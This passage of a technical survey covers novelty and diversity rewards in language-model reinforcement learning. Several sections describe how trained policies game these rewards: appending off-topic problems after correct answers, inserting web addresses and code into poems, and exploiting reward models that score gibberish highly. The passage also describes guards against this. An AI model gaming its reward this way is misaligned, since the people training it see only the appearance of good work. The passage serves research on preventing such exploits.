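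A milder change, to γ = 0.5, raised the share of distinct words to 0.37 without harming quality, which was 6.72. Halving α to 0.5 also softened the effect of a weak stabiliser, and quality was 6.04 at γ = 0.1. The paper's main comparison reports a quality of 5.92 for the setting listed here at 6.56, so small differences between these figures mean little. The drop to 3.44 is much larger than that discrepancy.

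On GSM8K, the same reduction in γ did less harm. The single-answer score fell from 76.3 to 73.3, while the best-of-ten score rose from 91.2 to 93.9. With α doubled to 2, however, the single-answer score fell from 76.7 to 63.5, and the best-of-ten score fell slightly. A developer therefore has to check the balance again after changing the task or either weight.

Reward models can also misjudge relevance. *HARVE* (2026) presents a method for making them harder to fool, along with a test set of 1,203 pairs of good and flawed responses. In one of the test set's five categories, the flawed response answers a related but different prompt. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini wrote the flawed responses to match the good ones in length and structure, so a reward model cannot rely on those features. Bobby's response would be harder to judge in one respect, because it also contains a correct answer to the right question.

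DQO's reward model comes from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. *Forty Shades of Blue* used a larger model from that family and found that it tended to favour long responses, even to prompts that called for short ones. This could offset part of the penalty for an off-topic addition.

### Predicting the prompt from the response

Another way to test relevance is to ask how easily a model could guess the request from the response. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2025), in *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box*, combine this test with surprisal. For a prompt x and a response y, their score is

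λ_v log p(x | y) − λ_o log p(y | x)

The first term, which they call value, is high if the response makes the prompt easy to predict. The second, which they call originality, is high if the response is improbable given the prompt. A good answer about houseplants should reveal that someone asked about houseplants, even if its advice is unusual, whereas a sentence about the Thirty Years' War would not.

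If the weights λ_v and λ_o are equal and both terms are sums over tokens, the test of relevance cancels out. By Bayes' rule, log p(x | y) − log p(y | x) equals log p(x) − log p(y), and log p(x) is constant because the prompt is fixed. The score then rewards text that is improbable regardless of the prompt. Franceschelli and Musolesi instead average each term over its own tokens, which gives relevance more weight per nat than surprisal when the prompt is shorter than the response. Their implementation also measures each token's probability relative to the most probable token at that position.

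The following example leaves out that last adjustment. Suppose a model assigns the houseplant question an average surprisal of 2 nats per token after the useful answer, 4 nats after unrelated text, and 2.2 nats after the useful answer with something added. As before, the useful answer has 20 tokens and a surprisal of 46 nats, and each random token has a surprisal of 15 nats. The off-topic sentence also has 20 tokens, with a surprisal of 60 nats.

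| Response | Value | Originality | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Useful answer | −2.0 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Off-topic sentence | −4.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Useful answer, then the off-topic sentence | −2.2 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Useful answer, then five random tokens | −2.2 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Random string | −4.0 | 15.0 | 11.0 |

The score rejects the off-topic sentence when it is the whole response, which neither a perplexity ceiling nor a gibberish detector would do. But adding that sentence to a useful answer slightly raises the score, since the model can still infer the question from the answer. The random string scores highest. Unrelated text makes the question about as hard to predict as it would be with no response, so irrelevance lowers the score by only a limited amount, while surprisal can raise it by much more. The relevance term therefore has to be combined with a limit on improbable text.

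### Poems with web addresses in them

Franceschelli and Musolesi tested the score on poetry with Llama 3 8B. They trained the model on requests that combined five tones with five forms, such as "romantic haiku", and tested it on those requests and on 25 new combinations. To measure value, they asked the original model to describe the poem in two words and computed the probability that it would answer with the requested tone and form. Training also included a KL penalty.

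The results depended on how value and originality were combined. With the plain score, all the poems were free of noisy text, as they had been before training. Other versions rescaled the two terms separately so that neither would dominate. Rescaling with the mean and standard deviation of each batch left only 76% of the poems for familiar requests clean, and 40% of those for new requests. With averages over the whole training run, the figures were 80% and 60%. A fourth version ranked the poems on each term, added the ranks and trained on pairs of the best and worst poems, which left 96% and 92% clean. Each percentage comes from only 25 poems.

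The noise included web addresses, fragments of code and unusual tokens in the middle of poems. One happy haiku from the batch-rescaled version has a web address after a line about green grass. The original model gives it a value of −3.11 and an originality of 1.58, for a total of −1.53 under the plain score. The untrained model's haiku for the same request has a lower total, −1.65, so in this case the address did not reduce relevance enough to make the poem score worse. The score did penalize a mysterious haiku with several addresses and computer commands, whose value was −4.96.

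A high value did not guarantee a good poem either. On familiar requests, the version with averages over the whole run got its highest value, −0.35, for a limerick that keeps repeating the words "poem" and "man". The plain score often led the model to copy known texts, including part of the Declaration of Independence for a reflective hymn and "Joy to the World" for a happy one. The copied poems had very low originality, but a familiar hymn is easy to recognise as a hymn. A policy could also raise its value by restating the prompt in its response, which would make the prompt easy to predict without answering it.

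The score had little effect in mathematics. When the researchers trained a model based on Mistral 7B with the plain score, its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 77.96% to 78.97%, or about 13 more problems out of 1,319. On MATH, a harder set, accuracy fell from 33.55% to 33.38%. Variety across the answers to different problems hardly changed on either set. The paper reports no cases of the model adding unrelated problems to its solutions, but such small changes suggest that training put little pressure on the model to find exploits.

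### Stopping at the answer

In both DQO examples, the unrelated material comes after a marker that introduces the final answer. A developer could therefore avoid judging relevance by stopping generation once the answer is complete, or by computing the diversity score only on the text up to that point. The paper does not report a test of either remedy.

A stricter answer checker would also help in some cases. Bobby's response contains two marked answers, 5 for the breaks and 14 for the dog. A checker that read only the last answer would have marked it wrong. The response about coins has only one marked answer, so catching it would require a rule forbidding any text after the marked answer.

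These rules suit mathematics problems with a single marked answer, but a letter or an explanation of houseplant care has no such marker. They also don't prevent the policy from putting its additions before the answer. It could write the puzzle about the dog and then answer the question about Bobby's breaks.

The experiments by Franceschelli and Musolesi provide indirect evidence on both points. In mathematics, they scored only the solution procedure, not the final answer, so text after the answer could not earn a reward. They did not compare this with scoring the whole response. For poems, they automatically removed common kinds of random text after the poem, during both training and testing. They could not remove such text from inside a poem, and that is where the web addresses appeared. This shows that cleaning up the end of a response is not enough, though it does not prove that the filter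 caused the noise to move inside the poems.

Scoring a fixed number of opening tokens is a cruder version of the same idea. In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics with a reward for differences in wording or formulas between responses. They tried computing diversity on the first 200, 500 or 1,000 tokens and on complete responses. Complete responses gave the best performance, and shorter sections did clearly worse. This result counts against a fixed cutoff, but it is weak evidence against stopping at the answer, which would keep all the reasoning that leads to it.

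Length limits are easier to apply to open-ended text, but they control only the amount of padding. When Hu and colleagues gave the diversity reward to all responses, correct or not, responses became extremely long and test accuracy fell sharply. A length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy remained poor. Part of the drop in accuracy may have come from rewarding variety in wrong answers, which a length penalty does not address. Accuracy held up when only correct responses could receive the diversity reward.

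A length limit also has to allow the longest legitimate answer. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* lists a maximum of 256 tokens for GSM8K responses. The solution to the coin problem needs only about 100, so even this low limit leaves room for a second problem. *Forty Shades of Blue* applied one length penalty to all prompts and found it insufficient because appropriate lengths varied. The paper suggests adapting the penalty to the prompt, which would leave less room for padding after an easy question.

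## Paying for novelty only when quality is high

Length limits, language checks and gibberish detectors each catch one kind of useless text. A more general guard is to make the novelty reward depend on quality, so that a bad response gets little novelty reward, whatever is wrong with it.

Developers can multiply the novelty score by the quality score, or use a gate, which adds the novelty reward only if a response passes a quality check. They can also set a quality threshold, discard every response below it and favour the most novel of the rest. The table compares these rules with simply adding the two scores, using four imaginary responses to one prompt. The gate and the threshold both require a quality score of at least 0.6.

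| Response | Quality | Novelty | Addition | Multiplication | Gate | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good and ordinary | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.9 | Kept |
| Good and new | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.40 | 1.3 | Kept |
| Gibberish | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.1 | Discarded |
| Correct with padding | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.56 | 1.5 | Kept and picked |

Adding quality and novelty gives gibberish a higher reward than the good but ordinary answer. The gate and the threshold give gibberish no reward for novelty. Multiplication cuts its reward to a quarter of what the good and new answer gets, but gibberish still scores slightly higher than the ordinary answer because the quality of the gibberish is 0.1, not zero.

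The padded answer ranks first under all four rules because the quality score in this example checks only whether the answer is correct. Suppose the scorer instead reads the whole response and lowers the padded answer's quality to 0.5. The padded answer then earns 1.2 by addition, 0.35 by multiplication and 0.5 with the gate, and it fails the threshold. The good and new answer now ranks first under every rule.

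### Multiplication and addition

DARLING, which groups responses by meaning, multiplies quality by a diversity score between 0 and 1. In mathematics, a wrong answer has a quality of zero, so the product is zero however novel the answer is. But if the classifier puts all eight solutions in one group, every diversity score is zero, so the product is zero for correct solutions too. A gate would still give them the full reward for correctness.

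For open-ended requests, the protection depends on where zero falls on the quality scale. A reward model trained on preferences learns only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change how answers compare. Suppose it gives both good answers in the table a score of 2 and the gibberish −3. The products of quality and novelty are then 0.2 for the ordinary answer, 1 for the new one and −3 for the gibberish. After adding 10 to each quality score, they are 1.2, 6 and 7, so the gibberish scores highest. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* argues for multiplication because it needs no weight to balance two scores on different scales, but a developer still has to choose the zero.

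The paper compared the two rules on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which corrects for judges' preference for long answers, and the number of distinct answers per prompt on NoveltyBench.

| Training reward | Win rate (%) | Distinct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained model) | 31.92 | 5.28 |
| Quality only | 48.74 | 2.08 |
| Quality plus diversity | 53.17 | 5.23 |
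| Quality times diversity | 55.15 | 5.49 |

Addition did not collapse and preserved almost as much variety as multiplication. On a set of creative writing prompts, it scored 69.2 against 68.8 for multiplication, a difference well within the margin of error. The comparison with quality-only training overstates the benefit of both rules, because DARLING also stops dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation. That change alone raised the quality-only win rate to 52.57, so the diversity score accounts for only about 2.6 of the 6.4 points gained with multiplication. The diversity score has a much clearer effect on variety, since quality-only training without the division still gave only 2.28 distinct answers.

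Standardisation may explain why adding the two scores still worked. Before adding them, the researchers subtracted the mean from each and divided by the standard deviation. If they did this within each group of eight, and a group contains seven equally good answers and one piece of gibberish, the gibberish has a standardised quality of −2.65 and each good answer has 0.38. If the good answers all mean the same thing, the gibberish has a standardised diversity of 2.65, which exactly cancels its low quality. If they instead fall into clusters of three, two, one and one, the gibberish has a diversity of 1.15. Its total is then −1.49, compared with 1.53 for a good answer whose meaning no other answer shares. Under these assumptions, addition is safest when the good answers already vary.

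Adding a novelty bonus to the quality reward worked less well in a study of story writing. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write stories, rewarding each one for the share of comparisons it won against seven others. A frozen copy of the model was the judge. In one version, they added a bonus for stories whose internal representations differed from the rest, regardless of quality. With the bonus, the win rate against the untrained model fell from 73.9% to 60.0% on one benchmark and from 69.3% to 48.9% on another, while the score on a third rose from 80.9 to 82.2.

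Gibberish probably did not cause the drops. The bonus was standardised and had a weight of 0.1, so in a group of eight it could add at most about 0.26, too little to make up for the 0.5 below average that a story would score if it lost every comparison. The bonus more likely favoured stories that were readable but worse. The second drop is weak evidence, because changing the order in which training introduced the judging criteria moved that win rate between 51.4% and 72.1%. The fall to 60.0% on the first benchmark stands out more, because the same changes moved that win rate only between 73.9% and 81.0%.

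### A clipped bonus for correct answers

DIVER, the method that Hu and colleagues developed for mathematics, combines a gate with a cap. A wrong answer earns nothing. A correct one earns

1 + λ × min(d, 0.65)

where d is its diversity and λ is 0.1 and shrinks during training. The bonus is therefore at most 0.065. One version measures d by differences in wording, and another by the share of a solution's formulas that appear in no other solution in the group.

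Accuracy fell sharply when every response could earn the bonus, as the previous section described. Hu and colleagues also tried giving it only to wrong answers, with similar results.

Such a small bonus can do this much damage because, when all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong, the bonus alone determines which ones training reinforces. GRPO's scaling then makes tiny differences in the bonus count as much as the difference between right and wrong on other problems. With the gate, all eight answers receive zero and the policy learns nothing from them. Hu and colleagues found that with the gate, even a fairly large λ reduced accuracy only slightly.

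DIVER also offers a theorem as protection. It uses potential-based shaping, which rewards an agent for the change in some quantity at each step and can leave the best policy unchanged. In DIVER the quantity is diversity, and the changes add up to the diversity of the finished response. For tasks that end, however, the standard guarantee requires the quantity to return to zero at the end, which would cancel the bonus. DIVER gives the final value as a reward, so two correct answers that used to earn the same reward can now earn different rewards. The theorem therefore doesn't keep the noise out, and DIVER has to rely on the gate and the cap to do so.

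The gate lets irrelevant material through if the answer is correct. Suppose a correct solution contains ten formulas, four of them found in no other solution, so that d is 0.4. Adding five irrelevant formulas that appear in no other solution would raise d to 9/15, or 0.6, which is still below the cap of 0.65.

Some evidence suggests that such padding was not common. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a language model acting as judge, ranked solutions from five models by completeness, logical consistency, relevance and efficiency. Heavy padding should have hurt both relevance and efficiency, yet DIVER's solution ranked first or tied for first in 76.4% of cases, compared with 31.7% for the next best model.

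The cap may have helped. In a sample of responses, DIVER's average diversity of wording was 0.70, already above the cap of 0.65, so a typical response would have earned no extra reward for more diverse wording. A model trained without any diversity reward had a higher average, 0.81, but solved fewer problems at the first attempt (40.7%, against 43.1% for DIVER).

### Adding the bonus after normalisation

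*ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) also rewards novelty only in correct answers. For each problem, it stores the embeddings of the six most recent correct answers. The novelty reward for a new correct answer is 1 minus its highest cosine similarity to any of these or to another correct answer in its group. Because only the closest match counts, a near-copy of one earlier answer gets almost no novelty reward, even if it differs greatly from the rest.

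ExTra adds the novelty bonus after GRPO has normalised the rewards by the group's mean and standard deviation, because adding it earlier would weaken the reward for correct answers. Suppose a group has three wrong answers and three correct answers, whose novelty scores are 0, 0.5 and 1. Without the novelty bonus, normalisation gives correct answers +1 and wrong ones −1.

| Answer | Bonus added before normalisation | Bonus added after normalisation |
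| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, novelty 1 | 1.56 | 2.0 |
| Correct, novelty 0.5 | 0.93 | 1.5 |
| Correct, novelty 0 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| Wrong | −0.93 | −1.0 |

The early bonus shrinks the gap between a wrong answer and an ordinary correct one from 2 to 1.24, while the late bonus leaves it at 2.

The order of adding the novelty bonus and normalising matters even more when all the answers are correct. Suppose five of six answers have a novelty score of 0.10 and the sixth has 0.12, perhaps because of one odd remark. Adding the bonus before normalising widens the gap from 0.02 to 2.68 and gives the five ordinary answers negative values, so training discourages them even though they are correct. Adding it after normalising keeps the gap at 0.02 and all six values positive.

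DARLING avoids the same magnification by not dividing any reward by the standard deviation. Its paper treats a reward model's score as true quality plus random error. When eight responses are almost equally good, most of the spread in their scores is error, and dividing by the standard deviation makes that error as large as a real difference in quality. Leaving out the division raised DARLING's number of distinct answers from 3.35 to 5.49 and its AlpacaEval win rate from 51.64% to 55.15%. It made little difference in mathematics, where a checker supplies exact scores of 0 or 1.

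In experiments with Qwen3-1.7B, ExTra's novelty bonus raised average pass@1 on six mathematics benchmarks from 47.1% to 51.1%, and pass@16 from 66.4% to 70.6%. The researchers also tested several weights and kinds of novelty in the full method, which adds a second technique for hard problems. Without novelty, the full method reached 48.0% pass@1 and 65.2% pass@16. A bonus for surprisal under the policy, which is highest for random tokens, raised these to 49.4% and 67.9%, and a bonus for embedding distance raised them to 52.0% and 73.2%. Surprisal is easily inflated by noise, but rewarding it did no visible harm when only correct answers could earn the bonus.

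At five times the usual novelty weight, the results fell to 41.6% and 60.9%, below those without novelty. The gate ensures that a wrong answer never ranks above a correct one in its group, but a large weight can still lead the policy to choose novel methods that fail more often. Suppose a standard method succeeds 90% of the time and has a novelty of 0.1, while an exotic one succeeds 40% of the time and has a novelty of 0.9. If a correct answer earns 1 plus its novelty, the standard method earns 0.99 on average and the exotic one 0.76. If novelty counts five times as much, they earn 1.35 and 2.2, so the policy gets more reward from the method that usually fails. Multiplying correctness by novelty favours the exotic method from the start, with 0.36 against 0.09, although its lead would shrink as the method became common.

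### Picking the most diverse good response

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, use a threshold. Their method, DivPO, builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses by making the chosen one more probable relative to the rejected one. Ordinary DPO often pairs the response with the highest quality score with the one that has the lowest. DivPO works in four steps:

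1. The model writes a pool of responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. Responses near the top of the score range form one set, and responses near the bottom form another. A parameter ρ sets how much of the range each set covers.
3. The most diverse response in the top set becomes the chosen one.
4. The least diverse response in the bottom set becomes the rejected one.

At ρ = 0, this is ordinary DPO. At ρ = 50%, the two sets together cover the whole pool.

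DivPO never directly rewards gibberish that has a low quality score, because such a response can't be the chosen one. It rarely discourages that gibberish directly either, because step 4 picks the most ordinary of the bad responses as the rejected one.

The threshold also depends on the range of scores in the pool. Suppose the scores run from 0.10 to 0.18 and ρ is 30%. A response then needs at least 0.156 to enter the top set. If the pool also contains a gibberish response that scores −0.10, the range grows from 0.08 to 0.28 and the threshold falls to 0.096, which lets in every other response. A fixed minimum score would prevent this.

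Lanchantin and colleagues tested the effect of ρ on stories. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to suggest five keywords for a title, counting keywords as more diverse when the model gave them lower probability. A copy without this training then turned the keywords into one-paragraph stories. The table shows the average number of different words in the 16 stories for each title, and a quality score from the reward model ArmoRM.

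| Model that supplied the keywords | Different words | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 766 | 0.1609 |
| Ordinary DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 814 | 0.1600 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.1528 |

Loosening the threshold increased variety but gradually lowered quality, with no sudden collapse. However, odd keywords could affect the stories only through a model that still wrote normal prose, so the experiment is a mild test of whether DivPO keeps noise out of longer text.

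### When the quality score is wrong

All these rules depend on the quality score. If it covers only the final answer, a padded response still passes, like those in the previous section that added problems after correct answers.

A reward model scores the whole response but can miss obvious faults. Lanchantin and colleagues noticed that ArmoRM did not lower its score when a response broke the five-word limit, so in their evaluations they set those scores to zero by hand. The fault could also affect training. They computed diversity from the total log probability of a response, which extra words usually lower, so a list of eight words could get a higher diversity score than a list of five and still pass the threshold.

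In another of their tasks, the model had to invent a person with a first name, birthplace and job. The training reward checked only that the output was valid JSON, a structured data format, with all three entries, so a random string would pass as a first name and count as a new one. Nonsense names were probably rare, however. In the most successful version, the average share of unique entries rose from 24% to 54%, while ArmoRM's score stayed at 0.141.

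More seriously, *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) shows that leading reward models can score gibberish above good reference answers, although plain random tokens scored low. A gate based on such a score would let that gibberish through and add a novelty bonus. Multiplying quality by novelty would do worse, because both scores would be very high. Capping the quality score would limit the product, but the gibberish would still pass the gate. A separate coherence check that does not share the reward model's faults would offer more protection.

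A faulty quality score can also produce strange text, even without a novelty reward. Motwani and colleagues trained one version of their story writer on a judge's scores for a fixed list of criteria. The training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the win rate against the untrained model did not consistently improve. Some of the stories contained stray non-English tokens, in one case in the middle of the opening sentence.

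Like the mixed languages in *Magistral*, such tokens therefore do not by themselves show that a novelty reward has failed. A comparison run without that reward can help separate the two causes, as can measurements of entropy and repetition. In this run, the policy's entropy fell to 73% of its initial value and a score for repeated phrases rose from 11.5 to 13.6. A policy that earned a novelty reward with random text would normally show higher entropy and less repetition. The test is not conclusive, because a policy can also get high surprisal under a frozen model by repeating one fixed string of unlikely tokens.

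### Promising failures

Even with a perfect quality score, a correctness gate gives a wrong answer with a promising new idea the same reward as one that repeats an old mistake. If the policy solves a problem in 1% of attempts, a group of six attempts contains no correct answer 94% of the time. The policy then learns nothing from either correctness or gated novelty, although exploration would be most useful on problems it rarely solves.

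Rewarding novelty in wrong answers is risky, as DIVER's experiments showed. CDE gives improbable wrong answers a bonus but caps it so that their reward never becomes positive. ExTra gives wrong answers no novelty bonus and reuses parts of them instead. When all answers to a problem are wrong, it cuts them into partial solutions and computes the policy's average entropy per token for each one. It smooths these values across similar partial solutions and selects the partial solution with the lowest value. In a later batch, the policy continues from there. The checker evaluates the complete solution, but training reinforces only the new part.

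The gain can be large if the method picks a good starting point. If the policy succeeds in 5% of attempts from the partial solution instead of 1% from the beginning, the chance of at least one success in six attempts rises from 6% to 26%.

Low entropy is only a rough guide to good starting points. The researchers took 600 partial solutions to 22 problems, had the policy continue each one 16 times, and compared entropy with the success rate. Within a problem, lower entropy was weakly correlated with more success (rank correlation −0.23). Entropy still correlated with success more strongly than the other 20 measures they tried, some of which used the correct answer. They expect the method to work less well for factual questions, because a model can write a fluent but false chain of reasoning with low entropy.

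Restarting from confident partial solutions can also narrow the search. Without the novelty bonus, the technique raised average pass@1 by 0.9 points over ordinary GRPO but lowered pass@16 by 1.2 points. With the bonus, it raised pass@1 by 4.9 points and pass@16 by 6.8. The researchers think this is because the bonus supplies a wider range of partial solutions to choose from.

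## Rewarding what can be learned instead of what is unpredictable

The guards described so far keep the novelty score and add a check on quality, language or relevance. Curiosity researchers have mostly tried instead to define novelty so that noise receives no reward.

### Reducible and irreducible error

Suppose an agent can look at either a learnable pattern or a random source, and its predictor starts with an average squared error of 4 on both. Over three rounds of training, the error on the pattern falls to 3, then 2, then 1, and stays there. The error on the random source stays at 4. So 3 points of the initial error on the pattern were reducible (epistemic) and 1 was irreducible (aleatoric), while all 4 points on the random source were irreducible. The table shows how much the agent would receive under three kinds of reward.

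| Reward | Pattern, at first | Pattern, once learned | Random source, always |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction error | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Fall in error per round of training | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Error minus the irreducible part | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rewards are higher for the pattern while there is something to learn, and then both fall to zero. But the agent sees only the 4. It can measure a fall in error only after training, and it never observes the irreducible part directly.

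Error can also come from the predictor's own limits, but in practice an agent may not need to separate this error from noise. *Curiosity-Critic* points out that subtracting whatever error a predictor will be left with directs the agent towards what that predictor can learn.

### Learning progress

Schmidhuber's remedy from 1991 was to reward improvement in the predictor. In its simplest form, the reward is

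r = (error before an update) − (error after the update)

with both errors measured on the observation that the predictor has just trained on. This makes the signal unreliable, as a coin toss shows. Suppose the predictor guesses 0.5, halfway between tails (0) and heads (1), and each update moves the guess a tenth of the way towards the outcome. After heads, the guess rises to 0.55 and the error on that toss falls from 0.5 to 0.45, a reward of 0.05. If tails follows, the error falls from 0.55 to 0.495, a reward of 0.055. The agent keeps earning about 0.05 per toss although the predictor has learned nothing useful. On a fresh toss, its average error after the first update is still 0.5.

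Learning progress monitoring, the method in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, compares the current error with an expected earlier one. A second network, the error model g, learns how large the predictor's error used to be for a given observation and action, before the latest round of training. The reward is

r = g(observation, action) − log(current squared error)

where g also predicts a logarithm. For a random source, the current error is sometimes above the expected value and sometimes below it, so the reward averages out to about zero. The paper proves that, under assumptions that include Gaussian noise, the reward is zero exactly when the predictor has gained no information. It also shows that comparing with a single earlier error can give a negative reward even when the predictor has learned something.

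Because of the logarithm, an agent could earn as much reward by refining an almost perfect prediction as by learning something new. Reducing the error from 4 to 1 earns ln 4, or about 1.39, and so does reducing it from 0.04 to 0.01.

### Subtracting an estimate of the noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues have the predictor output two numbers for each part of the next observation: a guess and a variance σ̂², which estimates how noisy that part is. The reward is the average over all parts of

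(actual − predicted)² − η σ̂²

where η sets how much of the estimated noise to subtract. The predictor trains by minimising

(actual − predicted)² / (2σ̂²) + (λ/2) log σ̂²

The first term reduces the penalty for errors where the predicted variance is high, and the second penalizes high predicted variance. With λ = 1, the best variance estimate equals the current average squared error. For the random source this is 4, so with η = 1 the reward is zero, as intended. But the squared error on the pattern is also 4 at first. If the variance estimate adapts faster than the guess, the pattern looks like noise and gets no reward either.

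Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to cleanly separate what can be learned from what is unpredictable. They add that the variance estimates may be unreliable in unfamiliar situations, which is where exploration takes the agent. In their tests, the method still outperformed ordinary prediction error, random network distillation and inverse dynamics features when an action-controlled television was added to *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*.

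### Controllable features and hindsight

A third remedy limits predictions to what the agent controls. Oh, Kim and Kim (2024), in *A Temporally Correlated Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard formula,

r = ‖φ̂(next state) − φ(next state)‖²

where φ(next state) stands for the inverse dynamics features from the original maze experiment and φ̂(next state) for the prediction of them. The method failed there once the agent could change the channel. It has even less to offer for generated text, because a language model chooses every token of its response, so the filter would have no reason to discard any of them.

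Jarrett and colleagues judge a prediction after the fact. In their example of the lost bet on a six, the loser can infer that the die showed one to five, and given that information the loss makes perfect sense. Their method computes a hindsight vector z from the state, the action and the outcome, and a second network uses z to reconstruct the outcome. The reward is

r = (reconstruction error)/λ + log [p(z | state, action) / p(z)]

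Without the second term, z could copy the outcome. The reconstruction would be perfect everywhere, and the agent would have no reason to explore. The second term raises the loss when z contains information that the state and action already supply, so training pushes z to contain only what was unpredictable. Jarrett and colleagues prove that the reward then vanishes for noise, but only if the networks can fit the environment exactly and training finds that fit. In practice, another network has to estimate the second term from a limited batch of examples.

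In the maze, one action covered the view with random pixels. An agent with an ordinary prediction-error reward chose that action endlessly, and the noise also badly impaired random network distillation. The agent with hindsight explored as well as it did without noise.

Their results on the Atari game *Bank Heist* are harder to interpret, because a high score there is weak evidence that an agent has escaped the noise. They measured exploration by game score, which hindsight raised greatly. But Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that an agent stuck in the game's natural trap, entering and leaving the maze to make banks reappear at random, scored highly by accident. When they subtracted the estimated noise, the agent covered more of the maze but scored less.

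Plain text contains no environmental randomness for hindsight to explain, so the reward would fall to zero for both good and bad text.

### Two recent tests

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* tested learning progress monitoring on the handwritten digits described earlier. The rewards for predictable and random transitions were similar from the start and reached zero after about 150 training steps. The method of subtracting estimated noise took about 400 steps, and during that time the random transitions could attract an agent.

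The next test was a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit. In one version a wall showed random pixels, and in another the idle action replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. Learning progress monitoring reached the most places in both noisy versions, 1,434 and 1,340. Without noise it reached about 1,269, slightly fewer than the 1,276 reached by a method that rewards distance from earlier states.

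In a third test, an agent drove a car in a valley and could take an extra action that replaced its observation with random numbers. The test measured what share of 100 regions of position and speed the agent visited.

| Reward | Without noise (%) | With noise (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning progress monitoring | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Disagreement among several predictors | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 | 28.0 |
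| Error minus estimated noise | 33.0 | 13.2 |
| Inverse dynamics features | 90.9 | 12.8 |

Noise reduced exploration the least for learning progress, but the method's lead over disagreement among predictors is uncertain because each figure averages only five runs and the standard deviation for learning progress with noise was 14.6 points. Without noise, four of the six other methods explored more, so resistance to noise may come with slower exploration in noise-free environments.

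*Curiosity-Critic* starts from a more ambitious reward, the improvement in the predictor's error over everything the agent has ever seen. Computing this directly would mean testing the predictor on its whole history after every step. But when these improvements are summed over a run, the intermediate errors cancel, and each observation contributes only its error when the agent saw it minus its error at the end of training. The paper therefore rewards

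r = (current error) − (predicted final error)

A small network, the critic, supplies the second number. It trains on the errors that remain after each update and averages over many of them, which smooths out the noise in one-step progress. If its estimate for a noisy place is too low, the agent returns there, and each return gives the critic another example to correct the estimate.

The test used the grid described in the first section, with one learnable half and one random half. The table shows the average error on the learnable half after 35,000 steps and the share of the last 5,000 steps that the agent spent there.

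| Reward | Error on learnable half | Time in learnable half (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction error | 7.11 | 0 |
| Random network distillation, fed the observations | 6.84 | 1.3 |
| Count of visits | 5.59 | 58.7 |
| One-step progress | 2.94 | 32.2 |
| None (random walk) | 2.35 | 42.6 |
| Random network distillation, fed the location | 2.22 | 52.8 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 | 70.9 |
| Curiosity-Critic with the true noise level | 1.74 | 95.3 |

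One-step progress did not fail completely, as prediction error did, but it still did worse than a random walk. A random walk is a strong baseline here because the grid has no obstacles and the agent starts next to the learnable half. A random walk would do much worse in a maze.

Time spent in the learnable half does not fully explain the errors. The agent that counted visits spent more time there than a random walk did, but its error was more than twice as large. A simpler critic, which kept a separate average for each cell, reached an error of 1.91 with only 32.0% of late steps in that half. The order and spread of the visits probably matter too.

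The two versions of random network distillation are the most informative comparison for text. The reward faded in the version that took the agent's location as input, because the same locations recurred. The other version took the random observation as input, which was almost always new, so the agent stayed with the noise. A generated response is more like the observation, because a policy that writes random strings hardly ever repeats one.

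### Prediction error over whole responses

*Navigate the Unknown* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies random network distillation to language models in a method called i-MENTOR, later renamed IMAGINE. Both networks take the question and the response as input, and the squared prediction error is the novelty score.

The method scores only complete responses. Scoring every partial response would overrepresent short openings, because every response has a short opening but few have a long one. In the paper's example, five responses of 253 to 701 tokens contain 2,434 partial responses.

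The score has no term for irreducible error. It naturally tends to fade as errors shrink, but the method divides each error by a running estimate of the errors' standard deviation, which may weaken that tendency. If all errors shrink tenfold and the estimate shrinks with them, the reward stays the same.

i-MENTOR also reverses the usual gate, because only wrong answers earn the bonus. It adds the bonus after GRPO has normalised the correctness rewards. If half the answers in a group are right, each wrong answer starts at −1. A wrong answer whose error is 1.5 times the standard deviation would then end at +0.5, so training would reinforce it. The method also omits the KL penalty.

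Gao and colleagues report gains from this arrangement, although accuracy fell sharply in the DIVER experiments when only wrong answers earned a diversity bonus. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 80.8% to 82.5% on GSM8K and from 67.1% to 71.3% on Countdown-34, a puzzle in which the model combines numbers to reach a target. The gain on GSM8K is not much larger than the reported variation of about one point for each method.

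The outcome may have been better because the bonus becomes rarer as the policy makes fewer mistakes. It may also have helped that the novelty networks are tiny and output a single number, which gives the policy little to exploit. Responses also became longer on a harder version of the puzzle. The paper attributes this to more complex reasoning, but the extra length could also be padding.

### Counting with coin flips

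*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds on the fact that text generation is a deterministic environment, so in self-contained tasks such as mathematics, only the reward is uncertain. Its method, MERCI, therefore tries to reward responses whose value is uncertain.

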